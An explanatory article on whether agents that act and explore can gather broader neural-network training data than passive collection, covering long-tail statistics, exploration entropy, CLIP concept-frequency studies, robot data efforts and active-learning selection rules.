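# Can Agents That Act and Explore Gather Broader Training Data for Neural Networks?

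## What does it mean to collect training data actively?

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An image recogniser starts as millions of adjustable numbers, and training nudges those numbers until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of photographs. The *training distribution* is the set of situations in those examples and how often each occurs. People usually gather the examples before training, by downloading pictures or leaving a camera running, without regard to what the network already gets right or wrong. This is *passive collection*. *Active collection* means choosing what to record or label next based on what the network has and hasn't learned.

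A household robot sent to fetch a mug might find it hanging from a hook under a kitchen cupboard, half covered by a dishcloth. Because its camera is low, the robot would see the mug from below and partly hidden, a view that very few photographs show.

### Where the training distribution is thin

Training lowers a network's average error, and the average weights each situation by its share of the data:

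average error = Σ p(s) × error(s)

Here p(s) is the fraction of training examples that show situation s. If one picture in 100,000 shows a mug from below, a network can get every such picture wrong and lose only a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy, so training puts almost no pressure on it to get them right. When p(s) is zero, there is no such pressure, and the network's answer depends on whether what it learned from other pictures carries over, as it sometimes does. Researchers call a situation *out-of-distribution* when it differs in kind from the training data or combines familiar elements in a new way, and they use such situations to test how far a network generalises.

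Camera position is a clean test because a researcher can change it without changing anything else. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 91.1% of the time with the camera in its usual place and 16.8% of the time when the camera moved. They then took the original *demonstrations* (recordings of a task, often of a person steering the robot, which a network learns to imitate), rendered the same moments from shifted cameras, and trained on both views. Success with the camera moved rose to 79.8%, although the new data contained no new tasks or movements.

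The shifted cameras in training came from the same families of positions as those in the test, so the extra views directly filled the gap in the training data. The 79.8% therefore does not show how well the network handles viewpoints in general. Huang and colleagues also blanked out the camera on the robot's wrist, which makes the network rely more on the one that moves. Still, *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites evaluations of similar models in which success fell from over 90% to below 30% under camera changes.

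*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found a comparable result with objects at odd angles. People and networks saw 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, and chose between two labels for each image. Four of the five image networks made no mistakes on upright objects. On rotated ones, the best of the five scored 70.1% (chance was 50%), while people with unlimited time scored 98.9%. The researchers had picked nearly half of the rotated images because another network failed on them, but the best image network still scored only 82% on the rest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better, at 97.7%. These models are old, and Gemini's score was already a sign that odd poses are not a permanent barrier.

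Training data can also have too little variety in wording. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning cut a two-armed robot's success rate by a relative 63.6%. Using random English words instead cut it by 91.2%, but they also left out what the robot should do, so the paraphrase is better evidence of sensitivity to wording.

The *long tail* consists of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. If a thousand situations each turn up once in 10,000 images, together they make up a tenth of what the robot sees. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) describes the same pattern in categories, where a few "head" classes supply much of the data and most classes have few examples each. Combinations of conditions lengthen the tail quickly. For example, twenty viewing angles,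 ten levels of covering and ten kinds of light give 2,000 versions of a single mug.

*Coverage* is how much of the range of possible situations a dataset contains, and the word means little until somebody states the measure. One common measure, which Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, set as a goal for exploring agents, is entropy:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

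where d(s) is the share of the agent's time that it spends in situation s. Entropy is highest when every situation gets an equal share. With four viewpoints of the mug in equal parts it comes to 2 bits; with 97% front views and 1% of each of the others, to about 0.24 bits. The catch lies in what counts as a situation. A robot that photographs a blank wall from a thousand positions scores very well if positions are what one counts. Chaplot, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Curiosity for Active Visual Learning*, wanted pictures for training an object detector, and so they asked for a different kind of breadth: many distinct objects, and little wall or ceiling.

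### Four ways to get the mug into the data

Downloading photographs is the easiest way to collect training data. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros noted that an image search for "mug" returned almost nothing but mugs with the handle on the right. They suggested flipping pictures left to right, which fixes the handles but can't turn a side view into a view of the underside. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large library of 3D models, notes more broadly that image datasets mostly show their subjects from the front. One could photograph objects in unusual poses instead, but *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) judged that impractical at the scale of the best networks of the time, one of which had trained on 300 million images.

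Larger web collections don't converge on one neutral sample of the world either. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that a network could identify which of three large modern datasets an image came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

Now suppose the robot's makers have ten million unlabelled photographs but can pay people to label only 10,000, which is their *labelling budget*. They can let the recogniser choose which ones. This is *active learning*. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives its premise as the idea that a learner can reach higher accuracy with fewer labels if it chooses the data it learns from. If the recogniser is uncertain about forty murky photographs of undersides, it can send those to the labellers before yet another side view. However, it can choose only from photographs that have already been taken.

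A robot with a camera on wheels can roll under the cupboard, tilt its camera up and record the base of the mug from thirty angles. Such a robot is an *embodied agent*, a real or simulated body whose actions change what it observes next. But moving the camera doesn't rearrange the kitchen. If the cloth is on the oven door, the robot can't record a half-covered mug by driving around. And if the cloth hides the handle from every side, the robot can't see the handle from any viewpoint. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot systems, states the general limit that a better viewpoint cannot uncover a concealed interior, so the agent has to intervene in the scene.

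With an arm, the robot can produce the rare combination on demand by dragging the cloth across the mug a few centimetres at a time and photographing each stage. Lifting the cloth away also shows what the ambiguous lump in the earlier frames was. The robot can then attach the recogniser's confident answer on the bare mug to those frames as a *pseudo-label*, a label that comes from a model instead of a person. The idea is old. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) quotes a 1971 remark by Barrow and Popplestone that a vision system might walk round an object to resolve ambiguities or, better still, prod it. Barrow and Popplestone offered no method for doing so, and the field did not pursue the suggestion.

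### Data that depend on behaviour

The difference between downloading and acting fits on two lines:

passive dataset: s ~ p(s)

acting agent: s ~ d(s | π)

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". The web has some fixed p(s), and more downloading from the same source adds covered mugs only at the rate that p(s) supplies them. The symbol π stands for the agent's *policy*, the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has observed. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the simplest version of the second distribution:

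d(s | π) = (1/T) × Σ dₜ(s | π)

The term dₜ(s | π) is the probability that an agent following π is in situation s at step t, and the sum runs over all T steps. In the same kitchen, an agent has zero probability of seeing the underside of the mug if its policy is to stay at worktop height, but a positive probability if its policy is to duck beneath cupboards.

Active learning falls between the two lines. It draws from q(s) ∝ w(s) × p(s), where the weight w(s) is large for items that the selection rule favours. The weight can raise an item's share from one in a million to one in a hundred, but an item with p(s) = 0 is never drawn, whatever its weight.

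When data depend on an agent's behaviour, examples are no longer independent draws from one fixed distribution, as statistical learning usually assumes. Ross and colleagues show that a policy that imitates an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. Errors compound because a first mistake takes the agent into situations the expert never visited, where it has no training to draw on. If ε is 1% and T is 100, the agent could make a mistake at every step, compared with one in total if errors did not compound.

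For data collection to be active, π has to respond to the learner's gaps. A robot on a preset tour of the kitchen also draws from some d(s | π), but its route does not respond to those gaps. Similarly, *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review, does not count a fixed camera path as active merely because it yields different views. One way to make π respond is a *novelty reward*, a score that the agent gives itself for reaching situations that are unfamiliar or poorly predicted. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) point out in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* that this makes the problem circular, because improving the policy requires an estimate of where it leads, and every improvement makes that estimate out of date.

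### Looking for an answer and looking for training data

Roboticists have long studied a similar-sounding idea called *active perception*. Bajcsy and colleagues define an active perceiver as an agent that knows why it wants to sense something, then chooses what to sense, and how, when and where. Their example is a robot making a Greek salad. It needs a knife but cannot see one, so it moves its head or shifts the bowl, and stops looking once the knife is visible.

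Gathering training data has a different stopping point from active perception. Chaplot and colleagues distinguish the two by timing. In active perception, the sensor moves while the network is in use, to improve its performance on the current task, whereas their own agent moves in order to train a better network for later. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes them by purpose, and describes active perception as resolving a pending decision rather than maximising coverage or accumulating experience.

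A view that hinders a task can be useful as training data. A robot that must fetch a mug now should leave a confusing low angle as soon as a clearer one is available, but a robot collecting data should stay there, because its recogniser has not yet learned to identify the mug from that angle. A robot can also save the frames it records during a task, such as making a salad, and train on them later, but most of those frames will show views that were easy to interpret.

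### One exploration problem

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that choosing photographs for a dataset and choosing where to send a robot are the same problem, and that two research communities had each addressed only part of it. In supervised learning, where a network learns from examples labelled with the right answers, researchers had mostly taken the dataset as given. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, they had studied exploration for decades, but largely inside a fixed simulator, which limits the agent much as a fixed dataset limits the network. The correspondence can be exact, since a labelled dataset is a simulator in which every episode lasts one step. The agent sees a picture, names it and receives a score.

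Their framework has two loops. The inner loop trains on whatever data source exists and may favour its most informative parts. Active learning and a curious agent in a fixed simulator both belong here. The outer loop changes the source itself. For example, if a simulated kitchen has no dishcloths, an agent will never see a mug covered by one, however long it explores, unless a person or program adds some. The three authors reserve the phrase "active collection" for the outer loop, which is narrower than the usage above.

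New data for the outer loop can come from a separate effort, as when engineers notice failures on covered mugs and commission pictures of them, or from the deployed system's own interactions. Those interactions may also be used to train a *world model*, a network that predicts what an agent will observe after a given action and can serve as the simulator. Relying on the system's own interactions risks what Jiang and colleagues call the bootstrap problem. A robot that finds mugs easily on the worktop keeps looking there, trains on more worktop mugs and becomes even more likely to look there. Eventually retraining changes nothing, because the network already fits all the data that its behaviour produces.

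As a remedy, they propose scoring each candidate task by how much the learner could gain from it, adding a bonus for distance from tasks already found and subtracting a penalty for distance from tasks that people care about. Without the penalty, the search can end up on problems that are hard and novel but useless. They have not tested this proposal experimentally, and they say they have no specific method for pursuing the score. The unification is persuasive as mathematics but less helpful for budgeting, because another photograph costs almost nothing, while another arm movement takes seconds and may break the mug.

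In *The Era of Exploration*, an essay that builds on the 2022 paper by a different Jiang, Yiding Jiang (2025) again accounts for the resources exploration uses by dividing it into two parts. *World sampling* is deciding where to learn, such as which documents, images or kitchens to use. *Path sampling* is deciding how to gather data once inside. A photograph needs only world sampling, because the network processes the whole image in a single pass. A kitchen also needs path sampling, because a robot can observe very little of it from the doorway.

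An agent with limited time must trade off how many environments it visits against how thoroughly it explores each one. In a hundred hours, a robot could spend one hour in each of a hundred kitchens or all its time in one. If it visits a hundred, it sees many mugs but never gets round to lifting a cloth to look for one underneath. Staying in one kitchen teaches it to find one mug under every fold of one cloth, but it may then fail in another kitchen. Yiding Jiang expects the best split to lie somewhere between these extremes and hopes for measured curves that would locate it, but the essay includes none. Its main evidence comes from Procgen, a set of simple video games with computer-generated levels, where Jiang and coauthors found that a stronger exploration strategy could double an existing algorithm's performance on unseen levels. Jiang acknowledges that similar successes with language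 models were still few in mid-2025.

The agreed target of path sampling is to reduce the model's uncertainty about the world it is in, but world sampling has no agreed target. Because there are infinitely many possible environments and a finite budget, people have to state which ones they prefer. Jiang expects this to happen piecemeal, with specialists building environments for their own fields long before anyone can automate the choice.

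## Why does adding more passively collected data help so little with rare situations?

If one frame in a million from a kitchen camera shows a mug from below, half covered by a cloth, ten times as much footage contains ten times as many such frames. How much this helps depends on how many examples a network needs and how much footage it takes to get them.

### Waiting for one frame in a million

Let p be the probability that a single frame shows the situation, and suppose for now that every frame is an independent draw. One frame misses the situation with probability 1 − p, and n frames all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

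P(at least one example) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million, this gives:

| Frames recorded | Chance of at least one example | Average number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 95.0% | 3 |
| 100,000,000 | almost 100% | 100 |

If each frame has a probability p of one in a million of showing a rare situation, more than a third of collectors who stop at a million frames will have no examples of it. A single example rarely teaches a network much. If the network needs 100 examples, the collector needs about 100/p frames, or 100 million, and about 117 million to be 95% sure of getting all 100.

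Video frames are not independent. A cloth that hangs over the mug in one frame still hangs there in the next. Suppose the situation comes in stretches of ten seconds, or 300 nearly identical frames at 30 frames a second. A camera records 100 million frames in 39 days, and on average 100 of them still show the situation. That is only a third of one encounter, and there is a 72% chance that the camera caught none at all. To record 100 separate encounters, it would have to run for 30 billion frames, or almost 32 years.

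Statisticians have a standard correction for clumped data of this kind:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames in each stretch and ρ is the correlation between frames within it. When the frames are exact copies, ρ is 1 and the effective number is the number of stretches. Even when ρ is only 0.1, with m at 300, 100 million frames estimate an average about as precisely as 3.2 million independent ones would.

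If p is zero, as it is for the base of a mug when the camera never drops below the worktop, the formula gives zero for every n. Collecting more frames also can't show whether p is zero or just very small, because after n frames without an example, a collector can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. After ten million such frames, p could still be zero or about three in ten million.

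A simple model shows how adding data affects a robot's ability to handle many rare situations. Suppose there are a million kinds of situation, and the kind ranked r occurs in proportion to 1/r, a pattern called Zipf's law that word counts roughly follow. Suppose also that a network can handle a kind once it has 100 independent examples of it. Each tenfold increase in data then multiplies the number of kinds the network can handle by ten, but the added kinds are so rare that together they make up only another 16% of what the robot meets. The last tenfold increase takes the dataset from 144 million examples to 1.44 billion, so nine-tenths of the data is needed to cover the final sixth of encounters. This growth is *logarithmic*, meaning that coverage rises by the same amount each time the data is multiplied by the same factor. Researchers have measured curves of this shape in real networks.

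### Counting concepts in web data

The best-known measurement concerns CLIP, a family of networks that learn from captioned web pictures to score how well an image matches a piece of text. Users can ask a CLIP model to pick the right label for a picture without training it on that set of labels, which researchers call "zero-shot" recognition. The name suggests that the model can handle things it has never seen. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) checked whether CLIP models had already seen the things they were tested on by counting how often those things appeared in the training data.

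"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs, then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. The concepts came from 27 test collections and were mostly objects such as goldfish, with some scenes and actions. An example counted only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image. To search the captions, the study reduced words to their dictionary forms and indexed each caption by the words it contained. To search the images, it used a separate tagging network.

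Performance on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(count)

"Exponential data" means that, under this equation, each further gain of b points takes ten times as many examples. If b were 10, for example, a model that scores 30% on a concept with 100 examples would need 1,000 to score 40% and 100,000 to score 60%. The phrase describes examples of a single concept, but with passive collection the whole dataset has to grow by the same factor. A photographer who can find wormsnakes needs 900 more pictures to go from 100 to 1,000, while someone downloading from a source where one picture in a million shows a wormsnake has to download about 900 million more.

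The line compares common concepts with rare ones inside one trained model, so it doesn't show how accuracy on a single concept changes as its examples increase. Common concepts may also score higher because they are easier to recognise, or because the test contains near-copies of their training pictures. Udandarao and colleagues checked the second possibility with a model whose 200-million-picture training set had lost the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests. Accuracy fell sharply, but the trend remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures with a deliberately different mix of concepts. Neither check changed the number of examples of one concept while holding everything else fixed, so the slope is good evidence that rare concepts lag, but only a rough guide to how much 900 more wormsnake pictures would improve accuracy.

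The same counts suggest that adding a different web crawl would help little. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost negligibly rare relative to the size of the datasets. Across four collections, the pairwise correlations in concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, despite big differences in size and filtering. A network can usually tell which large web collection a picture came from, but the collections have too few examples of many of the same things. Not every picture of a rare object is a usable example, either, because the picture and its caption had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection.

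Udandarao and colleagues then built a test, "Let It Wag!", from the 290 concepts that were scarcest across the collections, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried, which date from 2024 or earlier, did worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. The gap was as large as 20 percentage points. Among the larger models, however, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved and may not be permanent.

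### When a combination has never occurred

A situation can have a p of zero even when each of its parts is common in the data. For example, a dataset may contain plenty of pictures of mugs and of dishcloths but none that show both. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues tested this case in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025). Three of them had also worked on the 2024 study. They took two standard collections of captioned photographs and kept the examples whose objects had each appeared in a CLIP model's training data but never all together. Then they gave the model a caption and checked whether the right photograph was among its first ten choices.

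It did so about as often as for combinations the model had seen. Performance followed the geometric mean of the objects' separate counts, which for two objects is

average count = √(count of A × count of B)

Suppose mugs appear in 10,000 pictures and dishcloths in 100, for a geometric mean of 1,000. Multiplying either count by ten would raise the mean to about 3,160, but this takes 90,000 new pictures for mugs and only 900 for dishcloths. This is why Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often objects occur over enlarging the dataset. If either count is zero, the mean is zero no matter how many pictures there are of the other object.

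There is other evidence that common examples are partly redundant. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) discards image-caption pairs according to how frequent their words are, and reports better ImageNet accuracy than ordinary CLIP training while using 80% of the computation.

Finding a picture that contains a mug and a dishcloth is easier than understanding that the cloth covers the mug. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that a simple search engine could find all the mug pictures and then keep those with a cloth, without using any information about how the two objects relate. They studied only combinations of objects, and warn that success may be harder to predict when a model must match each property to the right object among several.

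Actions are a harder case. Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, studied a network that matches text with first-person video. They counted verbs, nouns and verb-noun pairs in its training captions and tested it on kitchen footage. Of 9,668 test queries, 713 paired a verb and a noun that both appeared in the captions but never together, as would happen if the captions mentioned cutting and onions but never cutting onions. The network did better on pairs that were in its training captions. Among those, it did better on the more frequent pairs, even after they accounted for how common each word was on its own.

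They then tested whether the network understood familiar pairs better. For a video of someone cutting an onion, they compared the network's score for "cut onion" with its scores for "cut tomato" and "wash onion". For pairs seen more often in training, the network scored the right noun more clearly above the wrong one, but the right verb slightly less so. They also adjusted the trained network's scores according to how often each pair had occurred in training, without changing the network itself. This improved retrieval but had little effect on its ability to tell which action went with which object. Some of the apparent benefit of more data can therefore come from familiarity with common pairs, which does little to help a robot distinguish cutting an onion from washing it.

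### Eighteen thousand times as many images

Concept counts leave out variations in how a thing looks, such as a strange colour, a partly hidden object or a drawing in place of a photograph. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image networks on changes of this kind. The networks' training sets ran from 1.2 million images to 22 billion. The team shifted colours, laid patterned masks over pictures, added other objects, and used blurred, noisy and artistic versions. Their measure was the attack success rate, the share of pictures a network had got right that it got wrong once they were altered. It fell with the logarithm of the training set's size:

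attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of images)

On this line, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion, an increase of about 18,000 times, lowers the rate from 36% to 23%.

Even that figure overstates the effect of data volume, because the networks with more data also tended to be bigger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the two effects together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a gain of 0.46 points, and a tenfold increase in model size with a gain of 12.5. At that rate, the whole 18,000-fold range in data accounts for about 2 points. The split between the two effects is uncertain because there were only 36 networks, which also differed in design and training method. In practice nobody trains a huge network on a tiny dataset, so the earlier, larger figure is still some guide to what developers gain when they scale both. Among CLIP models of one design, more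 data almost always helped.

The most robust network, a version of DINOv2, had trained on 142 million curated images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. One of the networks closest to it in robustness was nearly the same size but had trained on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that curation can matter more than volume. The comparison fits that conclusion but doesn't isolate the effect of curation, because DINOv2 learned from images alone and the other network learned from images paired with text.

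A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing what targeted data can do. The team took ResNet50, an older network that did badly on pictures with patterned masks, and trained it further on images, half of them masked. It then came close to human accuracy on a ten-category test, where six people stayed above 93% even under the heaviest masks. The improvement carried over to masks with other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to new colour schemes. A modest amount of the right data therefore corrected a weakness that training on a general collection of photographs had left, but only for the kinds of variation present in the new data.

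### What nine extra recordings bought

Driving simulators can change one condition at a time, so they allow a cleaner comparison between more data and different data. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, described each drive by five factors: countryside or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained driving policies in some combinations of these factors and tested them in others. Moving from countryside to city cut success by about 31% on average, as did moving from day to night. Rain cut it by about 7%.

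The paper's main result on data volume is an 11.8-point gain from increasing the number of training recordings from 5 to 14. But the 5 recordings were of spring and the 14 were of summer, so the gain reflects differences in both quantity and content. When all the recordings were of summer, average success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points for nearly three times the data. Switching from five spring recordings to five summer ones raised success by 7 points. A policy with a single autumn recording reached 51.5%, compared with 45.4% for five spring recordings.

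A policy trained on five recordings of winter snow scored 50.9% overall, almost as well as one trained on five summer recordings. When only one factor changed, the winter policy scored 98% and the summer policy 65%. This comparison is less fair than it looks, because each policy's one-change tests start from its own training conditions, so the two policies faced different drives. The results fit well with Mallak and Maalouf's more cautious statement that exposure to difficult conditions can partly substitute for scale.

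They also took a policy trained only on summer days in the countryside and added whole conditions to its training data. Adding summer nights in the countryside raised its success on city days from 60.6% to 70.1%, although the new recordings contained no city. When they added city days as well, success in city streets with animals, a condition still absent from the training data, reached 87.5%, compared with 63.6% for the original policy. Success fell slightly elsewhere, from 100% to 98.3% in the original condition after the first addition, and from 99.1% to 94.1% in winter snow once the data included all three conditions. These results come from simulation and use coarse categories such as "night", which covers many kinds of darkness.

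One result from the same experiments favours scale. Mallak and Maalouf kept the same 14 summer recordings but gave the driving policy image features from BLIP-2, a large network already trained on general image and text data. Average success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 57.2% to 88.5%. BLIP-2 took more than two seconds per frame, far too slow for a car, but features from a faster network, DINO, still gave 84.0%. The general data used to train these networks, though collected for other purposes, had covered much of what the driving recordings lacked.

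### Why scale might still win

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) gives a reason to expect results like that one. The essay appeared soon after OpenAI's GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern argued that simple networks become more capable and more general when they are very large and trained on very large and varied data. In Gwern's account, networks memorise whatever they can. A small set of sums is easy to memorise, but with enough different sums, a table of answers takes more space than a procedure for adding. Training then comes to favour the procedure, which also works on sums that were never in the data.

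This bears directly on the p = 0 case, because the arithmetic above counts examples, and a network that has learned a general rule may need none. Gwern also answers the objection that rare errors barely affect average error. As training continues, a network runs out of easy improvements, leaving the rare and difficult material. For instance, getting "he" and "she" right improves a text model's predictions by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet large models learn it. Gwern argues that if only real generalisation can handle the long tail, as critics say, then a model that handles it must have learned to generalise.

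Gwern concedes that some problems may be so rare that a network can do no better than memorise the few answers it has seen. Networks learn to generalise from problems in the middle of the range, which resemble one another without being identical. In the essay's example of the Procgen video games, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with new ones. More hours on the same few hundred levels would also have produced more data, but without the variety that additional levels provide.

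The web was unusually good at supplying variety. In his 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder calls web crawling a "Novelty Pump". He writes that once developers had removed duplicates, almost every newly crawled page contained something new, even if it was only a new kind of typing error, and that this kept language models from merely memorising. Most of the raw text was still poor. Removing repeated passages, cookie notices and the like cut one crawl from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, about an eighth of its size. In the formula for clumped data, language-model developers could keep raising n without a matching rise in ρ.

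*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of good, accessible text, a thousand times what GPT-3 used, and notes that no comparable public stock of robot data exists. Vedder nonetheless expects robotics to follow language models, starting with large-scale imitation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without further training, which he credits to its training on first-person human video and recordings of remotely controlled robots. He expects reliability to come from trial and error in simulators, which can also create rare scenes.

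### Buying variety by the hour

Companies are now trying to get a steady supply of new examples of physical tasks by paying people to film themselves. The American robot maker Figure announced its project in August 2026. In *Introducing Index*, it says that contributors in more than 100 countries had uploaded over 16 million videos in four months, and that 30 minutes of video were arriving every second. For every 1,000 hours, it counts 373 different tasks, 1,146 different objects handled, and 116 different environments. These numbers come from the company itself, which also says that internal results support the approach, but the announcement gives no success rates for robots.

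The number of environments matters most for the mug, because whether mugs hang under a cupboard depends on the kitchen. At 30 frames a second, 1,000 hours is 108 million frames, which looked like enough for a one-in-a-million situation, but those frames cover at most 116 kitchens. If one home in a thousand hangs its mugs that way, the chance of recording at least one such home is about 11%. At Figure's stated rate, though, 43,200 hours arrive each day. If every thousand hours added another 116 environments, and all of them were homes, contributors would film 100 such kitchens in about three weeks. The true pace must be slower, because many environments are workplaces and later videos revisit places that earlier ones showed. Still, thousands of people filming in their own homes would record many more kitchens than one camera running for 32 years.

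Figure's software also compares each segment of video with what the company has already accepted, discards segments that are too similar, and rebalances the rest with quotas for tasks and for clusters of similar footage. This is somewhat like active collection, since what the dataset already holds affects what enters it. But the process Figure describes does not respond to what the robot gets wrong.

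Other companies also complain about unbalanced data. *Robots Can't Stomach "Coarse Grain"* (Peng, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the business news outlet Yicai, quotes Zhu Xing, chief executive of the robotics company Ant Lingbo, as saying that some robot models did worse on some tasks than another model, despite having three to five times as much training data. Zhu blamed badly unbalanced data. Ant Lingbo has largely stopped buying ready-made datasets and instead orders recordings to suit its models' needs. Yao Maoqing, chief executive of the data supplier Mifeng, said there was already a glut of recordings of robots folding clothes.

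Executives made these statements without published measurements, and a supplier that sells specialised recordings gains from saying that ordinary ones are worthless. But there is a plausible mechanism. If 10 of 1,000 hours of recordings show plumbing repairs, adding 4,000 hours of folding reduces plumbing from 1% of the data to 0.2%. Since training minimises average error, plumbing mistakes then carry a fifth of their previous weight, and in a training run of fixed length the network trains on each repair a fifth as often.

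In the *Beijing News* article *Robots Start Buying Data from More People*, Zhang (2026) contrasts picking up a cup ten thousand times in one room with picking one up once in each of ten thousand kitchens, shops and warehouses. Yao told the paper that customers now wanted skills such as fixing pipes, repairing cars and cutting hair. He said typical requests were for around 10,000 hours of data in early 2025, and that by September 2026 some customers were asking for ten million. Buyers evidently want both more data and more variety.

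Robots already at work record all day at no extra charge, but *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, a 2026 newsletter essay, questions the value of their data. Most robots need to succeed 97% to 99.9% of the time to be useful, and the easiest way to achieve that is to keep their surroundings constant. Informative failures also become scarcer as the robot improves, so the p for useful examples falls. The essay cites a nut-fitting task on which Xiaomi raised success from 90.2% to 98% in about four months. A thousand attempts would have yielded 98 failures at the start and 20 at the end, and would yield one at 99.9%.

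The same essay estimates the number of possible situations. Describing a two-armed mobile robot and its surroundings takes 18 numbers for the robot and 6 for each object. If each number can take ten values, there are 10²⁴ arrangements with one object and 10⁷⁸ with ten. Most of these are irrelevant, and networks don't need an example of each, but no fleet of robots will cover the space by accident. The essay still predicts that scale will eventually solve the problem, provided that the growing number of robots do varied work and their owners share the data.

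### Gaps that volume closes slowly, and gaps it leaves open

Collecting more passive data does turn up more examples of mugs on hooks, but slowly, because only some homes have them. If p is the chance of finding one in an independent encounter, the first hundred examples take about 100/p encounters. On the log-linear trend, each further equal gain then takes ten times as much data. Whether this is practical depends on how much each encounter costs. Web pages were cheap enough that language model developers could afford many such increases. A robot company can use its budget better by adding more homes before recording more hours in each, and by removing duplicates so that they don't dilute the rare examples.

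A model may be able to recognize a combination that nobody has recorded without any examples of it, if the parts are common and the task is only to notice that both are present. In that case, more data about the parts helps, and it is best to collect more examples of the scarcest part. The evidence for this is weaker when the relation between the parts matters, such as when a robot must lift a cloth without pulling the mug off its hook.

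Passive data also lacks some situations because its source cannot produce them. Video of people at home shows human hands, so it never includes a robot's own gripper slipping on a wet mug handle, no matter how many hours are collected. The robot gets into such situations through its own mistakes, which depend on its grip, camera and policy. General knowledge about wet handles may help, but to record the slip itself, somebody has to let the robot try to pick up the mug.

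## Does choosing which images to label beat choosing them at random?

A company can often improve a robot's recogniser with photographs it already owns before sending the robot out to grip wet mugs. Active learning uses the recogniser to choose which of these photographs people should label. Picking the same number at random takes no effort to design and includes each kind of picture roughly as often as it appears in the collection.

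In careful comparisons, the best selection rules usually beat random selection by a few percentage points of accuracy. Some well-known rules do worse than random, mostly when there are few labels. Rules that select only confusing or unusual images are the most prone to this.

### Train, score, label, retrain

Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, describe active learning as a loop:

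1. People label a small starting set of images, and a network trains on it.
2. The network processes the remaining images, and a scoring rule uses its output to choose a batch.
3. People label the batch and add it to the training set.
4. The network trains again on everything labelled so far. The loop then goes back to step 2, until accuracy is good enough or the budget runs out.

In experiments, researchers rarely pay anyone to carry out step 3. Instead, they hide the labels in an existing labeled dataset and reveal each one when the rule selects its image. This lets them run many rules on the same images and compare each with random selection.

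Most scoring rules measure uncertainty. For each image, the network gives a probability p_c to every class c. Two common scores are

entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

margin = highest probability − second-highest probability

Uncertainty sampling labels the images with the highest entropy or the smallest margin. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes, and the margin is small when the two most likely classes have nearly equal probability. The entropy formula is the same one that measures coverage, applied here to the network's class probabilities for a single image.

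Diversity rules ignore these probabilities and use the network's features, a list of numbers z(x) that it computes for image x on the way to its answer. Images that the network treats as similar have similar features. Greedy k-center selection, often called Core-Set, repeatedly picks the image that is farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour:

next image = the x with the largest min ‖z(x) − z(y)‖

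The minimum runs over every image y that has a label or is already in the batch. The aim is to leave no image far from a labelled one.

BADGE, a method from 2020, mixes the two ideas. For each image, it treats the network's top answer as correct and works out how training on that answer would change the network's last layer:

g(x) = (p − ŷ) ⊗ z(x)

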